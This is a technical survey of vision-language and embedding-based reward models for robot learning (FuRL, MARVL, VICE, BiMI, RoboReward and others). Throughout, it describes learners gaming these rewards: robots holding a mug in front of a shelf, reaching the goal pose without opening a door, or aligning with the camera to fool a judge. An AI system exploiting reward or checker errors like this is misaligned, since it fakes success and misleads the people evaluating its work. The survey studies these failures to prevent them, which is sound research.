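| State | Similarity to goal | Similarity to "floor" | Similarity to "table" | Similarity to "gripper" | Probability, first list | Probability, second list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
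| Mug upright on the shelf | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.991 | 0.944 |
| Gripper holds the mug in front of the shelf | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.991 | 0.119 |
| Mug on its side on the shelf | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.991 | 0.973 |

The held mug no longer earns a reward because someone wrote a negative prompt for it, but a mug on its side still passes. A learner that is no longer rewarded for holding the mug may well learn to leave it on its side instead. Someone could add a negative prompt for that too, but only after thinking of it.

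Baumli and colleagues drew their negative prompts at random from the other tasks in the same environment, rather than writing them to describe likely failures, and kept them fixed during training. These negatives rule out doing the wrong task, but not necessarily doing the right task badly. The researchers did not test negatives written by a language model, which they left to future work.

Later work has used much shorter lists. *CURVE* (2025) trains an agent to improve photographs by rewarding it for making each one more like "a good photo of" the objects in it. Its only negative prompt is "a bad, saturated, blacked out photo of nothing", which names two specific faults, overexposure and blackness, and covers all others only with the word "bad".

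A negative prompt that names a failure also doesn't help if the scoring model can't recognise that failure. This may be why subtracting the wrong drawer's score did not fix Robometer. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still scored attempts that opened the middle drawer above those that opened the upper one. Its scores depended on the kind of task but not on which drawer the instruction named, so a negative prompt naming the other drawer provided no usable contrast.

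### What extra views leave open

Some requirements are invisible from any angle. With the camera from the earlier example, a 1 mm gap between a mug and the shelf covers a quarter of a pixel, so even two such cameras might not show that the mug isn't touching the shelf. Force is even harder to see, because fingers resting against a mug can look the same as fingers gripping it firmly enough to lift it. Video helps if the robot then has to lift the mug, because a loose grip will show. But no external camera can show whether an opaque mug with a lid is full.

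A camera near the point of contact might help with small gaps. In ten simulated manipulation tasks, Luo, Zhang and colleagues added a camera on the robot's wrist to MVR's outside views. Average success was 51% with the wrist camera and 54% without it. Success rose from 60% to 80% for pushing an object past a wall and for unplugging a peg, but fell from 50% to 20% for pushing a block backwards. With five runs per task, a 20-point difference can come from a single run. The experiment kept the task reward, so it can't show whether the wrist camera would stop a robot from faking contact.

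Several cameras can also lose sight of the same object at once. An arm reaching into a deep shelf may block the front camera while the shelf's side panel blocks another. Luo, Zhang and colleagues tested a humanoid walking through a forest of thin poles, which often hide parts of its body. The average return was 956 with MVR and 602 with the task reward alone. They report no single-camera run on this task, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of extra views. The poles are also fixed, whereas a robot arm can move, so a learner may discover how to hide the mug from every camera if doing so happens to score well.

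## What changes when the encoder is fine-tuned for the task's domain?

A second camera helps only if the encoder's embedding reflects what the camera shows, and CLIP's training did little to make the embedding depend on which shelf a mug is on. Fine-tuning continues the training on images from the robot's own setting, so that the embedding reflects only the differences that matter there.

The lightest version of fine-tuning leaves the encoder frozen and trains a small network, called a head, on its output. The head can learn from a fixed dataset before the robot starts, or from the robot's own attempts while it practises. A heavier version retrains the encoder itself.

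### What a head can recover

Suppose the embeddings for the two shelves have length 1 and differ in only one coordinate, which is 0.05 for the upper shelf and −0.05 for the lower. Their cosine similarity is 0.995. A head that multiplies this coordinate by 20 reduces the similarity to about 0. The frozen encoder's embeddings already contained the information that separates the shelves, but cosine similarity gave it almost no weight.

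The head also magnifies the effect of anything else that moves the coordinate. If the arm's shadow raises the coordinate by 0.05, the shadow counts for half as much as moving the mug to the other shelf. The head can learn to compensate if its training images include such shadows, but otherwise nothing corrects the error.

A head can't separate two images with the same embedding, but retraining the encoder might. Training examples can also add requirements that the goal sentence left out. For example, a reward trained on upright mugs as successes and fallen mugs as failures can learn to score upright mugs higher, even if the goal is only "a mug on a shelf".

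### Aligning the reward while the robot learns

*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) kept the LIV encoder frozen and trained heads while the robot practiced. It used ten simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a standard benchmark. The environment also gave a sparse true reward of 1 on success and 0 otherwise. The table shows average success over the ten tasks with fixed goal positions.

| Training reward | Average success |
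|---|---|
| Visual similarity alone | 0% |
| Visual similarity alone, with goal-baseline projection | 0% |
| Sparse true reward alone | 37% |
| Sparse reward plus LIV similarity | 28% |
| The same, with a helper agent | 54% |
| FuRL without a goal image | 70% |
| FuRL | 76% |

Adding the unadapted LIV score to the true, sparse reward cut success on the door-opening task from 50% to 0%. A plot of the gripper's path shows it moving to where it would be after opening the door, without touching the handle. The caption and the text disagree about whether the plotted run included the sparse reward, but the table shows that the robot failed even with it. The sparse reward can correct a false goal state only if the robot sometimes succeeds, which didn't happen here.

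The zeros for visual similarity alone differ sharply from the humanoid results of Rocamonde and colleagues. The zeros don't show whether the robot found false goal states or received too little guidance to learn.

FuRL adds one head to the image embedding and another to the text embedding, and the visual reward $r$ is the cosine between their outputs. If $o^+$ is a frame from a successful attempt and $o^-$ a frame from a failed one, the heads learn by reducing

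$$\max\big(0,\; r(o^-) - r(o^+) + \delta\big).$$

The loss reaches zero once the successful frame scores higher by the margin $\delta$. A similar term ranks later frames of a successful attempt above earlier ones. Before the first success, the heads rank frames by their distance in the original embedding space from a goal photograph, so they still depend on the unadapted encoder. A helper agent, trained only on the sparse reward, takes turns controlling the robot to get it out of dead ends.

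When the robot visits a false goal state in a failed attempt, those frames now serve as negative examples, so the state's score should fall. But every frame gets the label of its whole attempt, so the opening frame of a successful attempt counts as positive even if the drawer is still shut, and every frame of a near miss counts as negative.

Alignment raised average success over the helper agent alone by 22 percentage points with fixed goals, but by only about 7 (from 57.4% to 64.6%) when goal positions varied. Without the pretrained representation, Fu and colleagues' method did worse than the full version but better than the sparse reward alone, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from ranking the robot's own attempts.

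Every FuRL run in the table uses the sparse reward both as part of the robot's reward and as the source of the success labels. The results therefore show that alignment makes a visual reward more helpful alongside the sparse reward, but not whether the aligned reward could guide a new robot by itself.

### Separating scene from viewpoint in MARVL

*MARVL*, from February 2026, retrains the encoder before the robot starts learning. The researchers first plotted CLIP embeddings of images from five Meta-World tasks, each seen from three camera positions. The images clustered by camera position instead of by task.

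To correct this, they took frames from random trajectories, had the simulator render each scene from several viewpoints, and recorded which scene and camera produced each image. The dataset contained 500 images. Two encoders, both starting from CLIP, then learned to divide each image's content into a scene code $z_s$ and a view code $z_v$. A third network, the decoder $D$, had to redraw images from swapped codes:

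$$\hat{o}_{i,m} = D\big(z_s(o_{i,n}),\, z_v(o_{j,m})\big).$$

Here $o_{i,n}$ is scene $i$ seen from camera $n$. The decoder gets the scene code from that image and the view code from an image of a different scene $j$ seen from camera $m$, and it must draw scene $i$ from camera $m$. This works only if the scene code describes the arm and objects and the view code describes the camera. Other loss terms pull together the scene codes of the same scene from different cameras and keep each scene code close to the text embedding of its task's instruction. The researchers trained the decoder first, then the last four blocks of the encoders, and finally gave more weight to the text. They discarded the view encoder afterwards.

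None of the 500 images is labeled as a success or failure. The text term pairs each image with its task's instruction whether or not the task is complete, so training can move an image of a closed drawer closer to "open the drawer". Images matched their own instructions better after fine-tuning, which shows that the encoder can tell the tasks apart, but not that it can tell a finished task from an unfinished one.

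### MARVL's projection and threshold

The measure of progress comes mainly from the next step. *MARVL* splits each task into stages, each with its own sentence and target image. Let $e_{\text{start}}$ and $e_{\text{goal}}$ be the embeddings of a stage's first image and target image, and let $d = e_{\text{goal}} - e_{\text{start}}$. The projection works as it does with two sentences, keeping the part of the change since the start that lies along $d$ and shrinking the remainder $\epsilon$ at right angles to it:

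$$e' = e_{\text{start}} + c\,d + (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon.$$

The number $c$ measures progress along the direction from start to goal. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the program keeps a fifth of the remainder. It also projects the stage's text embedding, with "robot arm" as the baseline text. The score is the cosine between the projected image and text. The program moves to the next stage when the current image's similarity to the target image exceeds 0.997.

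The paper's proof that full projection makes the score rise with progress assumes, among other conditions, that $c$ rises with true progress on average. This assumes away the main difficulty, because a learner searches for exceptions to the average. In FuRL's door-opening example, the arm reached its final position while the door stayed shut. That state could lie far along $d$ if the arm accounts for most of the visual difference between start and goal. The supporting plots use expert attempts, which don't contain such states.

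The final step converts the score $\tilde r$ into the visual reward

$$r_{\text{visual}} = \sigma\big(100(\tilde r - \theta)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that MVR uses to turn a difference into a probability. The threshold $\theta$ is the 97th percentile of the scores in the first 10,000 steps of training. A score 0.05 below it earns about 0.007, and a score 0.05 above it earns about 0.993. The robot can therefore no longer build up much reward by staying in mildly promising states.

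However, $\sigma$ is an increasing function, so the threshold can't change which state scores highest within a stage. A false goal state that scores above $\theta$ receives nearly the full reward. Since $\theta$ comes from early, mostly random behaviour, it doesn't reflect what a better-trained robot can reach.

### MARVL's ablations and the transfer to Panda-Gym

On eight Meta-World tasks, agents trained with *MARVL* learned faster and succeeded more often than those trained with FuRL or the other visual rewards. *MARVL* matched a hand-written dense reward on tasks such as button pressing and exceeded it on pushing and door opening. The researchers then removed or varied one component at a time.

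| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Original encoder instead of the fine-tuned one | Consistently worse performance |
| No projection | Slower learning, similar final success |
| No division into stages | Slower learning, similar final success |
| No threshold | Slower and less stable learning; performance collapsed on button pressing |
| $\alpha = 0$ on drawer opening | Slower learning and lower final success |
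| Very high $\alpha$ on drawer opening | More variation between runs |
| Moving average or Kalman filter instead of the threshold | Successful learning, but less consistent across tasks |

Removing projection did not lower final success in the general ablation, but setting $\alpha$ to 0 did lower it on drawer opening. The benefit of projection may depend on the task, or the two tests may have differed in some other way.

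The researchers also tested the system in Panda-Gym, a simulator with a different robot arm and visual style. The system kept high success rates even though its fine-tuning data included no Panda-Gym images, while a version with the original encoder did much worse. The fine-tuned encoder had therefore learned something more general than Meta-World's appearance. It also worked with three camera positions in Meta-World. When the camera switched every five steps during an expert attempt, the fine-tuned encoder's score stayed fairly steady, while the original encoder's fluctuated.

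These experiments measure success rates, not how often the robot exploits the visual reward. In its comparison with the hand-written reward, the paper describes the system as relying solely on visual and language signals. But its formula adds 0.05 times the visual reward to the sparse true reward, so the experiments don't test the visual reward alone. The visual reward can still do harm at this low weight, because 20 steps at its maximum add as much as the true reward for one success.

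### Rewarding DINO and known rewards

Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, used more direct supervision. Meta-World's simulator can calculate a dense reward from the measured positions of the arm and objects, so they trained a head to reproduce that reward's ranking of images. If the true reward prefers one state to another and the head's scores differ by $\Delta s$ in favour of the preferred state, the loss is

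$$\log\big(1 + e^{-\Delta s/\tau}\big),$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds. It falls as the preferred state's lead grows. Only the order matters, so tasks with different reward scales can share one model.

The encoder is a frozen DINOv3. The head uses DINOv3's vector for each image patch, and together these keep much more information about position than one vector for the whole image. The inputs are two camera images, including one from the gripper, and a text embedding of the goal.

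The training data contained 169,018 distinct steps from 24 tasks. Expert attempts alone would have shown mostly good behaviour, so Krack and colleagues added random attempts and made the experts act randomly after each success. This gave the data broader coverage than demonstration datasets usually have. They point out that a reward learned only from demonstrations is undefined in situations the demonstrations don't cover, where an untrained robot spends most of its time.

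On new attempts at the training tasks, the head ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly when their true rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7 on a normalised scale. Accuracy fell for larger differences. Two nearly identical images can have very different rewards when an expert switches to random actions after solving a task, and the head couldn't tell exactly when an object slipped from the gripper. These errors are especially worrying in a reward, because a state just short of success may look like success.

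The model also transferred poorly from opening drawers to closing them, a task absent from its training data. Its pairwise accuracy fell from 93% on opening to 51% on closing, about chance level. Krack and colleagues attribute this to the model predicting gradual progress when the true reward for closing is mostly 0 or 1. The model ordered frames from expert attempts at closing more accurately, though still less accurately than for opening.

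To train robots, they added the shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the true success signal, using the head's score as $\Phi$. This term doesn't reward the robot for staying in a high-scoring state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a score of 0.9, it equals −0.009 for each step the robot stays there. A false goal state is therefore much less attractive than it would be if the robot were rewarded at every step. The robots solved most of the eight tasks, but all eight were in the head's training data and the reward still included the success signal. Krack and colleagues caution that the usual guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't strictly apply, because images show only part of the state.

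This approach also needs a known reward for training. A simulator can supply one, and the head can then score images from a real robot. The evidence for that step consists of plots of expert attempts at picking up a cube, which couldn't be compared with a true reward because the real setup had none.

### Retraining on the policy's own states

Fine-tuning corrects the reward on its training images and similar ones, but a learner may then find high scores on other images. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) describe this problem in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, where the reward comes from a classifier network that estimates the probability that an image shows success. They argue that a fixed classifier can avoid exploitation only if its failure examples cover the whole state space, which nobody can photograph in advance.

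The alternative is to let the robot find the missing examples. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018), from a different group than FuRL, introduced a method called VICE. A person supplies examples of success. As the robot practises, the classifier learns to separate those examples from the states the robot has just visited. The robot then trains on the updated reward, and the cycle repeats. If the robot begins holding a mug in front of the shelf, images of the held mug become failure examples and their score falls.

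In simulation, VICE beat a fixed classifier whose failure examples came from random behaviour. In one task, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. With the fixed classifier, it finished an average of 2.71 or 3.93 metres from the goal, depending on how Fu and colleagues formulated the objective, so in one version it ended up farther away than it started. With VICE, the averages were 0.64 and 0.62 metres. VICE also did better than the true reward for being at the goal, probably because its score guided the robot along the way.

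Singh and colleagues adapted VICE to a physical robot arm and added human feedback. At regular intervals, the system showed a person the highest-scoring state since the last question and asked whether it was a success. They chose high-scoring states because only those can be false successes. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Reward | Mug onto coaster | Cloth over box | Book onto shelf |
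|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier with human answers | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| VICE with human answers | 100% | 100% | 100% |

This is stronger evidence than the experiments that kept the true reward at every step. The person answered only 25 to 75 questions per task, one for every 250 to 500 steps. Those answers still provided some true reward, and mug pushing failed without them. With ten trials per result, smaller differences could be noise.

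Even when VICE succeeds, its final classifier may not be safe to reuse, because it has learned about the states this robot visited and a new robot may visit others. The classifier therefore still needs McKinney and colleagues' test, which trains a new policy from scratch. The original VICE draws its failure examples from the current policy, so once the robot stops visiting a false goal state, that state drops out of the data and the classifier could score it highly again. Singh's version draws them from a store of past experience, which should make this less likely.

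### How retraining can penalise real successes

VICE treats every state the robot visits as a failure example, including successes. With equal numbers of the person's examples and the robot's states, an ideal classifier outputs

$$D(s) = \frac{p_E(s)}{p_E(s) + p_\pi(s)},$$

where $p_E(s)$ is how common state $s$ is among the person's examples and $p_\pi(s)$ how common it is among the robot's states. For a held mug that never appears in the examples, $D$ is 0 once the robot has visited that state.

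Suppose 80% of the examples show a mug on the shelf with its handle to the right, and 20% show it with its handle to the left. If the robot always leaves the handle to the left, $D$ is 0.2/1.2 ≈ 0.17 for the handle on the left and 1 for the handle on the right. The task was only to put the mug on the shelf, but the reward strongly favours one kind of success. If no example had the handle on the left, that outcome would score 0, like the held mug.

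The classifier rewards resemblance to the examples rather than success itself. Irrelevant differences can also affect it. If the person took the photographs in the morning and the robot practises in the afternoon, the light alone may separate the two sets. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) warns that when a classifier separates the goal examples from the robot's states too easily, the reward becomes sparse and gives the robot little guidance. It recommends regularisation, which limits how closely the classifier fits its data. Singh and colleagues trained their classifier on blends of two images, with the labels blended to match, which made its output change more gradually.

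Human answers reduce the conflict because the system adds newly confirmed successes to the examples. Some conflict remains because the classifier draws its failures from stored experience, which still includes the confirmed state. More varied examples also help. In the bookshelf task, the examples showed books in different slots, and the robot learned to use more than one.

### An adversarial DINO reward for images

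In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied a similar cycle to Stable Diffusion 3, a text-to-image model. They froze DINOv2 and trained a head to score reference images above the model's own images. They then trained the image model to raise its images' scores, while continuing to train the head on the new images.

Another copy of the image model trained on a fixed reward, the plain DINO similarity between its images and the reference images. Human judges preferred images from the model that used the retrained reward over this copy's images in 75.2% of comparisons for aesthetics and 66.3% for quality. The model with the retrained reward also had a 72.4% win rate for aesthetics against the original model. Text accuracy in the images rose from 0.59 to 0.69, although the reward didn't measure it directly.

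Mao and colleagues used a different rule for PickScore, a CLIP-based model of human preferences. They retrained it only when the generated images scored higher on average than the references, which they took as a sign of exploitation. The final PickScore was nearly the same with retraining as without it (22.78 compared with 22.82), but judges preferred the quality of the images produced with retraining in 70% of comparisons. Training on PickScore still tended to reduce quality relative to the original model, so some bias remained.

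The reference images came from another generator, Qwen-Image, so the head learned to favour images that resemble Qwen-Image's. Every image from the model being trained counts as a negative example, however good it is. When Mao and colleagues used anime pictures as references, the same procedure made the model produce anime. This is useful for changing an image's style, but a robot reward would need reference photographs varied enough that their incidental features didn't become part of the goal.

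### Why pixel robustness is not enough

The DINO reward is adversarial in the sense that two networks train against each other. In work on robust encoders, the adversary is a small change to the image. A typical method searches for the change $\delta$, limited to $\varepsilon$ per pixel, that moves the embedding most, then trains the encoder $\phi$ to reduce that movement:

$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\|^2\Big].$$

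Here $\phi_0$ is the original encoder. R-LPIPS applies adversarial training to a perceptual metric, and researchers have trained CLIP encoders in similar ways. Adversarial training should help when an optimiser can adjust pixels directly, as in Gal and colleagues' first attempt to edit images with CLIP. A robot instead changes images by moving objects.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 4 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. A mug in the camera image covers about 500 pixels, and moving it to the lower shelf changes about 1,000 pixels, many of them by at least 100 levels, or 25 times the limit. The training therefore provides no protection against an embedding that confuses the shelves. For the same reason, it doesn't protect against an arm that swings across the lens.

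Robustness can make the reward less accurate when a small visual difference matters. If the quarter-pixel gap under a hovering mug differs from the shelf by 16 levels, the pixels along the mug's base change by only 4, which is within the limit. The encoder would then learn to ignore the evidence that the mug isn't resting on the shelf. No published experiment seems to have trained a robot on an adversarially robust CLIP score alone and measured true success, so it is unclear how often this happens.

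## Can a vision-language model catch false successes that similarity misses?

Fine-tuning can make an encoder respond to the right details, but the reward still measures closeness between two vectors. A success check replaces or supplements that measure with a vision-language model's judgment of whether the robot did the task. The model receives the last image of an attempt, or the whole video, and outputs either yes or no, or a grade.

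A cosine similarity merges the details of a scene into one number, whereas a vision-language model can answer a separate question about each detail that matters. For the mug, the program can use the model to check whether it is upright, which shelf it is on and whether the gripper has released it, and count the attempt as a success only if every answer matches the goal. With a video, it can also check events, such as whether the mug stayed put when the arm moved away.

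However, asking a vision-language model a question adds no information to the image, so if the gripper is hidden, the model can only guess whether it is holding the mug up. The Stanford robot arm that lined up with its camera was exploiting a vision-language model's grades rather than a cosine similarity score.

### Success detection as a yes-or-no question

In an early version of this idea, *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Flamingo, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, on short clips that people had labelled. Each clip came with a question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?"

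They compared Flamingo with detectors that other teams had built for each setting. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes a detector passes and the share of failures it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

| Test | Flamingo | Purpose-built detector |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated house, new attempts at known tasks | 83.4% | 80.6% |
| Simulated house, known tasks, new agents | 85.0% | 85.4% |
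| Simulated house, new tasks | 59.3% | 49.9% |
| Real robot inserting gears, usual camera | 94–96% | 98–99% |
| Real robot inserting gears, different camera | 90–91% | 51–78% |

Fine-tuned Flamingo performed well with a new camera but did only a little better than chance on new tasks. Without fine-tuning, it was close to chance even on known tasks. Current models are much stronger, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

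The rate of false successes also depends on how a program combines verdicts on several clips. In the simulated house, an attempt counted as a success if any of its clips passed. If a failed attempt has ten clips and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, the attempt has about a 40% chance of counting as a success. For the gears, the first clip had to show a failure and the last a success. With the same error rate per clip, a failed attempt has about a 5% chance of passing under that rule, which also rejects scenes that looked finished from the start.

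Du and colleagues used Flamingo to pick out successful human demonstrations for a robot to imitate. The resulting policies succeeded in 55% to 75% of trials, depending on the gear and whether the robot was inserting or removing it. Because people produced the demonstrations, Flamingo was not tested against a learner that could exploit its errors. Du and colleagues recommend studying the effects of false positives and false negatives before using such a detector as a reward.

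### Veto, gate and reward

How much a learner can exploit a checker's errors depends on where the checker enters the process. If the checker is used only as a final veto, the robot trains on some other reward, and the experimenter runs the checker on the finished policy and discards the policy if it fails. The verdict then doesn't influence training, but some optimisation pressure returns if the experimenter keeps training new policies until one passes. If each bad policy independently has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will. A veto also can't repair a policy, so if every policy ends up holding the mug in front of the shelf, the experimenter learns about the problem but still has no working robot.

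A gate uses the verdict during training to control the dense reward. The simplest gate pays the similarity score $R(s)$ only if the state passes. Early in training almost nothing passes, so the robot gets no guidance. A softer gate caps the reward of states that fail:

$$r(s) = \begin{cases} R(s) & \text{if the state passes} \\ \min(R(s), \theta) & \text{if it fails.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the standing mug has a cosine similarity of 0.30 and the held mug 0.33. With $\theta = 0.28$, the held mug drops to 0.28 if it fails the check, and the standing mug keeps its 0.30 if it passes. The similarity score still guides the robot up to 0.28. But if the checker also passes the held mug, the held mug keeps its 0.33 and ranks first. So a learner can exploit a gate wherever the encoder and the checker make the same mistake.

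The checker's output can also be the whole reward. The encoder's errors then no longer matter, but the learner can exploit any error the checker makes, even in states whose embeddings are very different from the goal's.

### When most passes are false

When successes are rare, even an accurate checker can pass mostly failures. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed, and the checker passes 90% of successes and 5% of failures. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 succeed and 90 of those pass. The other 9,900 fail, and 495 of those pass. Only 90 of the 585 attempts that pass, or about 15%, are successes.

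In general, if a share $\pi$ of attempts succeed and the checker passes a share $t$ of successes and $f$ of failures, the share of passes that are real is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

On a benchmark where half the attempts are successes, 95% of the attempts this checker passes would be real successes. Its balanced accuracy is 92.5%, higher than any of Flamingo's results in the simulated house. If only 1% of attempts succeed, the checker could pass no more than about one failure in a thousand to keep 90% of its passes real.

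The effect on training depends on which failures pass. If the robot repeatedly imitates its own passing attempts, each round multiplies the frequency of each kind of attempt by its pass rate, then rescales the frequencies to sum to 1. The table compares two checkers that both pass 5% of the initial failures. One makes random errors, so any failure has a 5% chance of passing. The other passes every failure in which the gripper holds the mug in front of the shelf (495 of the 9,900) and rejects the rest.

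| Round of training | Real successes, random errors | Real successes, held mug always passes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| 2 | 76.6% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 12.8% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 6.6% |

With random errors, a success is 18 times as likely to pass as a failure, so training soon corrects the poor start. With the systematic error, the held mug passes more often than a real success, so holding the mug gradually becomes the dominant behavior. A vision-language model tends to give similar answers about similar pictures, so its errors are probably closer to systematic than random.

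A failure becomes more common relative to real successes whenever the checker passes it at a higher rate. An extra question about the gripper could reverse this for the held mug. If the question cut the held mug's pass rate to 20% and left the rate for real successes at 80%, the ratio of successes to held mugs would grow fourfold each round. A strict checker can also do harm by rejecting real successes. If it passes 60% of them and 70% of held mugs, it will train the robot to hold mugs.

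### False positives and false negatives in three games

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) argues that false positives generally do more harm than false negatives. Its reward models use similarity scores from CLIP or X-CLIP, a related video encoder, rather than a model's answers to questions. But the paper proposes a yes-or-no reward, and its argument also applies to success checks.

The experiments used three games in which an agent rarely receives reward, including the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. In addition to the game's own reward, the agent earned visual reward for appearing to follow the instructions in a written walkthrough. In all three games, agents with the unmodified visual reward scored lower than agents with no extra reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, they received visual reward for falling off cliffs.

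The theoretical argument treats the visual reward as an estimate $h(s)$ of what the agent can still earn from state $s$. If the goal is $n$ steps away and each step discounts the reward by $\gamma$, the correct value is $\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state 100 steps from the goal is worth 0.37. If the reward model wrongly treats an instruction as complete and puts the agent 50 steps from the goal, the estimate rises to 0.61. An existing result limits the loss from using such estimates when they are pessimistic, meaning that

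$$\max_a \big(r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[h(s')]\big) \ge h(s).$$

The estimate $h$ for a state must not exceed what the best next action appears to offer. One overestimate can break this condition, which worsens the bound on the loss. The paper concludes that false negatives keep the bound intact. But the condition as written can also fail if $h$ is too low in the next state, so the difference between overestimates and underestimates is less clear-cut than the paper's informal theorem suggests. A worse upper bound also doesn't prove that the agent will do worse.

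To test the claim, the researchers started from a perfect reward model and added errors. One version withheld $x$% of the rewards for reaching subgoals. The other kept those rewards and added one-off rewards of 0.1 at places covering $x$% of the map. The false rewards lowered scores more than the missing ones did. But a game has few subgoals and a large map, so the same percentage can produce many more false rewards than missing ones. This reflects the usual situation in training, where failures far outnumber successes, but it means the experiment doesn't show that one false positive is worse than one false negative.

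### BiMI's binary reward

The paper's solution is BiMI, short for Binary Mutual Information. For each instruction, the reward is

$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[p \ge \hat q] - \bar p,\; 0\big).$$

The first term is 1 if the similarity score $p$ reaches a high threshold $\hat q$, and 0 otherwise. The term $\bar p$ is the instruction's detection rate under the previous version of the policy, so a rate of 30% reduces the reward for a new pass to 0.7. The agent can earn this reward only once, so it can't build up reward by staying in a false goal state.

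The researchers choose the threshold $\hat q$ from examples in which an agent did follow the instruction, so that a set share of them pass. Because these examples include no failures, this method doesn't control how many failures pass.

The table shows the scores for two reward models, with and without BiMI. Pixl2R bases its reward on the current frame, while ELLM- uses the change over a stretch of play. An agent receives the exploration reward for reaching unfamiliar states.

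| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, plus exploration | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- with BiMI, plus exploration | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

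The paper reports that BiMI improved performance by 67% with Pixl2R and 22% with ELLM-. These figures match the average percentage change over the three games, and most of the gain comes from Minigrid. Crafter scores fell with both reward models. BiMI alone never beat the exploration reward, although the two combined gave by far the best scores in Montezuma's Revenge. BiMI also reduced the share of false rewards, including those for falling off cliffs.

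*MARVL* later said that BiMI "has not effectively solved the false positive problem". It didn't test BiMI, so this is an opinion, though the Crafter scores give it some support. *MARVL* acknowledges that its own system may also produce false success signals, and calls for human checks when the system controls a physical robot.

### Training a judge on artificial failures

A general-purpose model may judge robot videos better after training on examples of failure, but public robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) created failures by changing the instructions paired with successful videos, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. It also cut successful videos short. Together with ordinary robot attempts that people had scored, this gave 45,072 training examples, each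 graded from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete success).

They used this data to fine-tune two versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, and compared them with 20 other models on 2,831 test examples. The 8-billion-parameter version had the lowest average error, at 0.665 grades. GPT-5 mini came second at 0.691, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained for robotics, came eleventh at 0.906. The comparison covers models from 2025 and earlier, so newer ones may do better.

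GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage, because Lee and colleagues used it to help create the artificial failures and to discard examples whose grades failed its check. People then checked every remaining test example, but they could see GPT-5 mini's reasoning while doing so. On the robot attempts that people had scored from the start, GPT-5 mini's error was 0.862, compared with 0.768 for the fine-tuned model.

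Without the artificial failures, the smaller fine-tuned model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. But these failures show competent behaviour that is paired with the wrong instruction or stops early, which doesn't look much like a robot that has learned to produce a misleading final image. Average error also doesn't measure how easy a judge is to exploit, because grading a near miss as a success counts the same as grading a success as a near miss.

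The grading rules could also cause trouble for the mug task, because they list failing to release the gripper as an example of a minor fault, which still allows a grade of 4 out of 5. The instructions for creating failures with grades 2 to 4 also rule out commands about letting go. A judge that followed the rules perfectly could therefore give a 4 to a robot that placed the mug on the shelf but never released it.

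### RoboReward's robot experiments

Before choosing a five-point scale, Lee and colleagues compared different kinds of learned reward on three simulated tasks. Robots learned almost as fast from a learned progress score as from the simulator's true success signal, but a learned yes-or-no reward did significantly worse. The true signal was also yes-or-no, so the problem was probably errors in the learned reward, since an error reverses a yes-or-no reward but may move a progress score by only one grade. This is a reason for caution about BiMI's approach, though BiMI rewarded separate instructions instead of whole attempts.

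More accurate judges also produced better robots in these simulations, with a correlation of 0.83. The judges in that comparison were versions of one model at different stages of training, so the correlation may be weaker across models that make different kinds of error.

Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, using only a grade at the end of each attempt as the reward. In a comparison run, a person supplied the reward instead. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

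| Reward | Move toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

This is a direct test, because the models' grades were the whole reward, but the optimisation pressure was light. Each run lasted 6,000 steps, or about 86 full-length attempts. The learning method also kept the original policy fixed and changed only the noise that the policy turns into actions, so the robot was limited to movements the policy could already produce. A longer or less restricted search might have found more of the models' grading errors.

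Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 badly misjudged some attempts. It gave 5 out of 5 when the gripper fell to one side of the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but 2 out of 5 when the robot did open the drawer. It also gave 5 out of 5 when the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel, a case similar to the mug held in front of the shelf.

When Lee and colleagues asked the model to describe these videos, it identified the objects correctly but described key events that hadn't happened. According to its descriptions, the gripper closed on the handle of the shut drawer and pulled, and the robot placed the monkey on the towel. The captioning model in the Reward-Zero experiments made the same kind of error. Asking about specific details may therefore not help when the model describes what usually happens next instead of what the video shows.

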